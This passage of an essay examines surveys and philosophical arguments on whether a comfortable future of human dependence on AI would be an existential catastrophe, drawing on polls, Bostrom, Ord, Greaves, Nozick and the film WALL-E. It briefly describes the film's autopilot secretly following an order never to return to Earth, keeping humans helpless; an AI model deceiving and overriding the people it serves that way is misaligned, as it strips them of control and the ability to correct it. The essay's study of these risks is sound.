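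These answers suggest that most people thought they could still go back, but they don't show whether people think their grandchildren could. A third of those surveyed never used AI in their personal lives, so going back would change nothing for them. AI tools have also become much more capable since August 2025, so the answers may be different now.

A few remarks from interviews and open-ended answers hint at what people believe. The teacher who told Pew that adults who remember a world without AI should pass on curiosity to children seemed to think there is still time, but only while those adults are alive. The daily chatbot users who feared dependence but kept their habits may have assumed they could stop later, as smokers often do, or may not have thought about it.

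Some researchers are much more pessimistic. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a loop in which people who think less well rely on AI more, which weakens their thinking further. Society might eventually dismantle so much of what it needs to function without AI that going back becomes practically impossible, even if everyone can see the danger. At least one expert in Saeri and colleagues' survey was similarly pessimistic. The public might agree if someone explained the argument, but nobody has tested this in a survey.

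A pollster could easily describe a country in which most people can't do their jobs, teach their children or repair the power grid without AI, then ask how long recovery would take if people decided they wanted it. The answers could range from a few years to never. Separate questions about individuals and the country would help, because an adult might relearn how to write a letter in a month, while a country might need decades to train engineers.

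### What would make people act?

The fourth test is about what people want done. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings about AI would make Americans most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, and the paper argues for more public pressure to regulate AI.

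On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 people compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least persuasive, and repeated this 15 times. Because they had to choose, they couldn't call every danger very important.

The messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Those about existential risk did worst overall and ranked last or second-to-last for most groups. No theme was about dependence.

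One can only guess how a message about dependence would have done. A message about pupils who can't write a paragraph by themselves might have appealed to people as the messages about children did. But when the foundation's focus groups discussed children, they repeatedly mentioned two teenagers whose suicides news reports had linked to chatbots. Their fear was for children's safety, so a message about homework might not be nearly as persuasive. A message about humanity becoming unable to run its own affairs might have done as badly as the ones about extinction.

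Trippenbach and colleagues offer several reasons why existential risk did so badly. People avoid thinking about death, find rapid growth hard to imagine and pay less attention to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they haven't tested these explanations for AI. If the last explanation is right, dependence should be easier to communicate than extinction, because people have already noticed themselves asking a chatbot to do a simple sum.

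The low score for existential risk means that messages about it were less likely to make people act than messages about jobs, not that people think extinction would be minor. The Argument's poll also found a gap between belief and priority. Although 27% of voters thought AI would probably cause extinction, only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or 25% of all voters, left AI off that list.

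This makes the fourth test less useful. If people can expect extinction and still care more about other issues, then the fact that they don't demand action on dependence doesn't show that they think it would be mild.

### Restraint, school rules or limits on AI

People could ask for self-restraint, rules for schools, or limits on AI itself. The focus groups suggest that many would start with self-restraint. Participants cared about losing their jobs to AI but rarely saw this as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. If people feel personally responsible even for keeping a job that a company wants to automate, they will probably feel at least as responsible for keeping their minds sharp. The interviewees who called themselves lazy for using chatbots already felt this responsibility.

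Self-restraint also appeals to people because they trust themselves. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 90% of Americans trusted themselves at least somewhat to use technology responsibly, but only 57% trusted individual people in general. Most people therefore have little reason to want a rule limiting their own use, though many may want one for others.

Children are the obvious group to protect with rules, since few adults expect a ten-year-old to resist letting AI do their homework. People who told YouGov that they worry about children's development, or told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in education, might support requiring schools to teach and test some skills without AI, but neither poll included a question about such a rule. The 66% of Americans who trust schools to use technology responsibly might also be happy to leave the decision to teachers.

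There is more evidence about views on limiting AI itself, though most of it concerns AI in general. In a survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, voters were more likely than experts to want AI development to slow down. More than half of both groups thought that international treaties and organisations should manage AI's risks, while about 26% of voters and 15% of experts preferred to leave this to companies. These answers don't show which risks people had in mind, and a voter who wants slower development because of terrorism might have no objection to chatbots in schools.

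When pollsters ask about particular uses, people want humans to stay involved but generally don't want to ban automation. The Argument found that voters opposed a ban in most industries, with software engineering and manufacturing as the exceptions. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 81% wanted both an AI and a human to read their medical scans, while 14% wanted only a human and 3% only an AI. Most people would want a human involved even if the AI had proved more accurate.

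That preference would help prevent dependence, because a hospital that needs a human to read every scan has to keep training people who can. But it probably has more to do with trust than with preserving skills. Patients want a second opinion, and a tired radiologist who approves whatever the AI suggests would hardly give them one. To keep their skills, radiologists would have to examine some scans before seeing the AI's answer, which takes longer and costs more.

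Voters also told The Argument that they would support a jobs guarantee or a basic income if AI caused some of the widespread problems people fear. A jobs guarantee could keep people practising their skills, depending on the jobs. A basic income would protect people from poverty but would not stop them becoming helpless. People whose main concern was preventing dependence would probably choose differently, which suggests that voters think first about lost income when they imagine AI going badly.

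### A decline, or a catastrophe with no box to tick

These results may mean that people see dependence as a serious but ordinary decline, like worsening public health or falling school standards. They expect it, dislike it and worry about their children, but don't think it will end civilisation. It is also possible that people would call a helpless humanity a catastrophe, but surveys haven't given them that option.

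The second reading has some support from how researchers classify risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classifies risks to human autonomy as systemic risks, along with effects on jobs, and loss of control as a malfunction. A pollster who used those categories would have one for people making less informed choices and another for AI that nobody can control, but neither would fit well for a society that couldn't function without its machines even though they obeyed perfectly.

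People can also describe more dangers than a short list allows. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reports that people raised a wide range of risks when given specific scenarios, although earlier work had suggested that many knew of only a few. People might likewise give much more alarming answers if asked about a town whose AI systems fail for a month than if asked whether AI makes people lazy.

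Still, missing answer options can't be the whole explanation, because people in open-ended interviews could have called dependence a catastrophe in their own words, and few of those whom researchers quote did. They mostly talked about small losses of their own. The students in Budapest did describe catastrophes, but mostly violent ones in a distant future. When Americans could judge the change in human nature as a whole, far more expected it to be a mixture of good and bad than mostly bad. The first reading is therefore more likely to be true of most people, at least for the next ten years or so.

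The two readings may also be compatible, because they can apply to different stages of dependence. A father who sees his daughter use a chatbot for every essay may reasonably call it a shame but not a disaster. If he were told that in 60 years nobody would be able to write, teach or run a hospital without AI, or know how to regain those abilities, he might well call that a catastrophe. Many survey questions have covered the first stage, but hardly any have covered the last.

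## Should a comfortable but helpless future count as a catastrophe?

A future in which everyone is safe, content and helpless would be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent and lacked most of the value it could have had. Philosophers have long disagreed about how much a contented life can lack and still be good. Whether the loss would be permanent is more a question of fact, which depends on things like what knowledge survived, whether people wanted it back and whether the machines would prevent them from using it. There is reason for alarm whichever philosophers are right, because a society that can't repair or correct its machines may not stay comfortable.

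### What the definitions cover

In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He described several ways to lose that potential without extinction. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest control over nature anyone could achieve. In flawed realisation, humanity reaches it, but the result is dismal and beyond repair.

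Life on the Axiom in *WALL-E* looks like stagnation, since it has hardly changed for centuries. But a helpless society could be highly advanced if its AI systems kept making discoveries that no human understood. Because that society wouldn't be stagnant, it would be a catastrophe in Bostrom's sense only if something else was badly wrong with it.

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) counts as existential catastrophes both the permanent collapse of civilisation and unrecoverable dystopias, in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Ord sorts dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. Rulers enforce some, like the one in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Others are undesired, meaning that nobody wants them but people can't coordinate to leave, or desired,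 meaning that most people want to live in them.

Contented but helpless people would be living in a desired dystopia, if that is a dystopia at all. The Forum's example is a busy society of digital minds that feel nothing and so have no welfare, however well they seem to be doing. The Axiom's passengers are a harder case because they have feelings, mostly pleasant ones.

A society that became helpless and recovered after two centuries wouldn't meet either definition. The EA Forum classes even a worldwide collapse as a global catastrophe, not an existential one, if people recover from it, and a comfortable decline might not be as bad as that. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* raises the question of whether a catastrophe must be a specific event, or look catastrophic. Bostrom's and Ord's definitions require neither. Helplessness might become permanent without any visible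 disaster, for example when the last person who could repair a chip factory dies peacefully.

### How permanent, and how bad?

Permanence is rarely certain. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that a 1% chance of falling shouldn't stop a worldwide dictatorship from counting as an existential catastrophe. She prefers to measure the loss in expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their likelihood. An event is then an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the expected value that immediate, painless extinction would destroy. She suggests 90% as the threshold but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

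In a simplified version of this calculation, whether helplessness counts as a catastrophe depends on *v*, the value of a permanently helpless future as a share of a capable one, and *r*, the chance of a full and fairly quick recovery. The expected share of value lost is (1 − *r*) × (1 − *v*).

| Value of a helpless future compared with a capable one | Loss with a 1% chance of recovery | Loss with a 50% chance | Loss with a 90% chance |
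|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 45% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 80% | 20% | 10% | 2% |

If a helpless future is worth 10% of a capable one, it is a catastrophe at the 50% threshold when the chance of recovery is below about 44%. If it is worth 80% of a capable one, it is not a catastrophe by the same threshold, even if it lasts forever.

On this approach, the passengers in *WALL-E* may have been in great danger despite the film's happy ending. Greaves describes a dictatorship that can't be overthrown, though its subjects don't know this and reasonably keep hoping for freedom. She holds that the catastrophe happens at the takeover, whether or not anyone finds out. The autopilot's secret order never to return to Earth put the passengers in a similar position. If their chance of getting home was tiny, they had already suffered an existential catastrophe. Their return was then a very lucky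 reversal, which Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt call an existential eucatastrophe. This makes the Center for AI Safety's use of the film to illustrate enfeeblement easier to defend than the ending suggests.

We can't get the value of *v* from the calculation, though. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp object that defining existential risk by lost value relies on values that most people don't share. Their objection matters more for a comfortable but helpless future than for a nuclear war, which is wrong under almost every moral theory.

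### What contented people might have lost

The best-known argument that contentment isn't enough comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose *The Experience Machine* (1974) imagines a device that can give people any experience they like. They float in a tank with electrodes on their brains, convinced that they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in for life. He thought they want to actually do things, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that humans didn't make. The most disturbing thing about such machines, he wrote, was "their living of our lives for us".

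Much of this applies to the Axiom. Its passengers do very little, and it is hard to be brave or resourceful where nothing is difficult. But they aren't hallucinating, and their friends are real. Nozick later added that most people would prefer a life that gets better to one that gets worse, even if both contained the same amount of happiness. Someone might also prefer a human history that gets better, though nobody lives long enough to experience all of it.

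Experiments have made the refusal to plug in look less solid. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Dan Weijers found that 84% of participants refused, but about a third of them gave reasons that the story rules out, such as the machine breaking down. When Weijers asked about a stranger who had already spent half their life on such a machine, 55% chose the machine. Removing the status quo's advantage accounted for only 12 points of the roughly 40-point shift, and the rest came from choosing for someone else and removing other distractions.

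Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine that they were already on the machine. The Encyclopedia reports that only 13% chose to leave, but that figure seems to come from a version in which their real life was in a maximum-security prison. Among students who were told nothing about their real life, or that they were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, about half chose to leave. Each version had only 24 students, but the results suggest that people born into helplessness would be less eager to leave it than people today are to avoid it.

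Another experiment comes closer to the passengers' situation. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that made people happy but left them in the real world, and the share who accepted rose from 29% to 53%, the Encyclopedia reports. Many people may therefore object to the machine because it is an illusion, and the Axiom hardly is one. But the pill didn't take away anyone's abilities, so the experiment doesn't show how people would judge that loss.

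A defender of the passengers' way of life would also have to explain what the passengers achieve. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) cites the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, who argue that fully automating a task almost certainly reduces what people achieve through it. People could find achievement in other activities, but helpless people can do few of them.

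People in such a future would also lack self-government. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, hold that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel and the slave couldn't stop him. Likewise, people who couldn't correct their machines would depend on those machines continuing to serve them well.

Nozick told readers to ignore the question of who would service the experience machines. For a real society, that question may matter more than any other. Suppose the machines have a 0.1% chance each year of a breakdown that nobody can repair. Over 700 years, about as long as the Axiom spent in space, the chance of at least one such breakdown is about 50%. The 0.1% is invented, but even a small yearly risk becomes large over many centuries. Machines that never break down could still carry out an instruction that no longer makes sense.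 These risks should worry even people who care about comfort but not about achievement or freedom.

### What they might not have lost

Hedonists about welfare believe that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it. If hedonists are right, the passengers have lost nothing important unless they would have been happier as capable people. A hedonist can admit that the passengers are ignorant and lazy and still think their lives are going well.

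Hedonists could still count a comfortable future as a catastrophe, though. Classical utilitarians add up everyone's happiness. According to the EA Forum, they could regard even a world where everyone lived like the most privileged people in today's richest countries as a dystopia, because if it were permanent, people would have missed out on far greater happiness. By the same reasoning, a civilisation that spent eternity on one cruise ship would be a disaster because so few people would be there to enjoy it. But classical utilitarians might consider it a great success if machines looked after trillions of helpless, blissful people across the galaxy.

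Danaher offers a different defence in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), arguing that paid work is bad for many people and that its disappearance could be welcome. He shares the worry that automation threatens achievement, but thinks people could find achievement in games and virtual worlds. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who described playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, yet people still study chess for years and take pride in winning.

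This is a good defence of life without work but not of helplessness, because Danaher's players have skills, discipline and goals. A society of superb chess players who couldn't grow food would depend on machines as completely as the passengers do, but would have lost much less of what Nozick thought important. Its people might also recover more easily, since they would still know how to learn something difficult.

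*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), a Google DeepMind review of research on wellbeing and work, gives qualified support to the idea that people can live well without jobs. This depends largely on whether they chose to stop working and keep control over their lives in the long run. It also depends on whether they have other sources of what work provides, such as volunteering or hobbies, and support from social norms and safety nets. The first generation to give up work might meet these conditions, but its helpless grandchildren wouldn't have chosen their situation and couldn't leave it.

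People also hope that machines will take the drudgery and leave the rewarding work. This used to be broadly true of automation, because the jobs most exposed to it tended to be less satisfying. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compared 417 occupations and found that the pattern no longer held with 2023 estimates of which jobs AI could affect. It also cites John Maynard Keynes's 1930 warning that an end to scarcity would leave mankind "deprived of its traditional purpose".

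A more down-to-earth reply is that everyone is already helpless in most respects. Someone with type 1 diabetes will die without insulin and doesn't know how to make it, but nobody calls their life a catastrophe. City dwellers would go hungry within days if lorries stopped delivering food. So a person can depend completely on a system and still live well. But diabetics depend on other people, who understand insulin, can train successors and work for several competing companies. If no human understood insulin, patients would have nobody to turn to when something went wrong.

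### What recovery would take

To recover, people would need surviving knowledge, a reason to use it, time to learn, and machines that did not stop them. Losing any one of these could prevent recovery.

Records preserve only part of a skill. *Designing everyday automation with well-being in mind* (2020) cites research by Aporta and Higgs on how Inuit lost wayfinding skills after satellite navigation became common. Each generation had taught these skills to the next. A written description of a route can't replace an experienced person who corrects a beginner's mistakes.

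People can recover a lost skill if someone elsewhere still has it. Traditional long-distance navigation had died out in Hawaii by the 20th century, but it survived on the Micronesian island of Satawal. In 1976 Mau Piailug, a navigator from Satawal, guided the canoe *Hōkūleʻa* from Hawaii to Tahiti without instruments, and he later taught Hawaiians to do the same. If everyone in the world relied on the same AI systems, there might be no one left to teach a lost skill.

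Motivation may be the hardest condition to meet, because comfortable people have little reason to spend ten years learning surgery when a machine does it better. Greaves rejects defining potential as the value to be expected if humanity acted as well as possible, since many catastrophes are catastrophic precisely because people won't act that way. Her objection applies strongly to the claim that a society which could recover but doesn't want to still has its full potential, since contented people might stay helpless only because they don't want to change. If they understood what they were giving up, their choice would deserve some respect, but they would also be making it for descendants who might want something else.

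People would have the most time to relearn lost skills while the machines still work, but they would also have the least reason to do so. After a sudden breakdown, like the one in Forster's "The Machine Stops", they might starve before they could learn. Suppose each generation of 25 years has a 1% chance of deciding to relearn and succeeding, and the machines have a 0.1% chance of a fatal breakdown each year. The breakdown would then come first about 70% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that comfortable helplessness could end in disaster as well as in recovery.

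The passengers in *WALL-E* meet all four conditions, with a lot of luck. The captain can learn about Earth and farming from the ship's computer. The passengers have time because the ship can go on feeding them. They become motivated to go home because a robot finds a plant, after centuries of having little reason to think about returning. The machines allow recovery only because the autopilot has no backup and has an off switch that the captain can reach.

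The film is also vague about what the passengers have recovered from. They have regained some of their abilities and control over where they live, but robots still work beside them, and nobody knows how they would manage if the robots broke down. Even if they came to depend on the robots again, they would be on a planet where they could practise living without them.

### How people judge permanent losses

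In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied how laypeople judge extinction, and one of their experiments included a permanent loss that killed nobody. They asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order. These participants then said whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or between 80% and everyone dead. Those who chose the second difference considered extinction uniquely bad, as would someone who cared most about losing the chance to recover.

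The researchers tried five versions of the question on 1,251 British and 855 American participants.

| Version | Found total loss uniquely bad: Britain | Found total loss uniquely bad: United States |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe leaves people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| Kills people, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
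| Kills people, and survivors would reach a utopia | 77% | 67% |

The sterility version is the closest to a helpless future. When no one died, about twice as many British participants found the total loss uniquely bad. The American increase was smaller and could be due to chance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on immediate victims and neglect the long term. A comfortable, helpless future has no obvious victims, so people might see little wrong with it. Or they might pay more attention to what humanity had permanently lost, as the British participants seem to have done.

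The comparison with universal sterility is limited because sterility leads to extinction within a lifetime, while helpless people could have children for thousands of years. Sterility would also cause great distress, unlike a comfortable future.

In the utopia version, the researchers described a future better than today's in every conceivable way. They specified that nobody would suffer from war, crime or sadness, but not whether people would run their own affairs. Some participants may therefore have pictured a world much like the Axiom, and most still thought that losing the utopia would be uniquely bad.

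Schubert's *The psychology of existential risk* (Practical Ethics, 2019) describes laypeople's views on the badness of extinction as "relatively unstable", because small changes in wording have large effects. Their views on a comfortable but helpless future would probably be at least as unstable, since few people have had to form any.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that 66% to 70% of participants in three samples from the United States and China thought extinction within about a century would be bad. Most of the others thought it would be neither good nor bad. In the American sample that rated possible reasons why extinction would be bad, the strongest were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. People tended to consider extinction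 bad even if nobody suffered.

That last finding is some evidence that comfort alone wouldn't reassure them. The loss of progress is harder to apply here, because machines could preserve every scientific discovery even if no human understood any of them. Coleman and colleagues didn't ask about helplessness, but they recommend that future research compare extinction with catastrophes that humanity survives.

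Schubert's method could easily be adapted to test whether people share Bostrom and Ord's view that permanence is the main danger. Participants could compare three futures: one in which humans remain capable, one in which they are comfortable and helpless for 200 years and then recover, and one in which they stay that way forever. If most saw a greater difference between the second and third futures than between the first and second, they would be treating permanence as the main danger. If they saw a greater difference between the first and second, the prospect of recovery would matter less to them than it does to the two philosophers.
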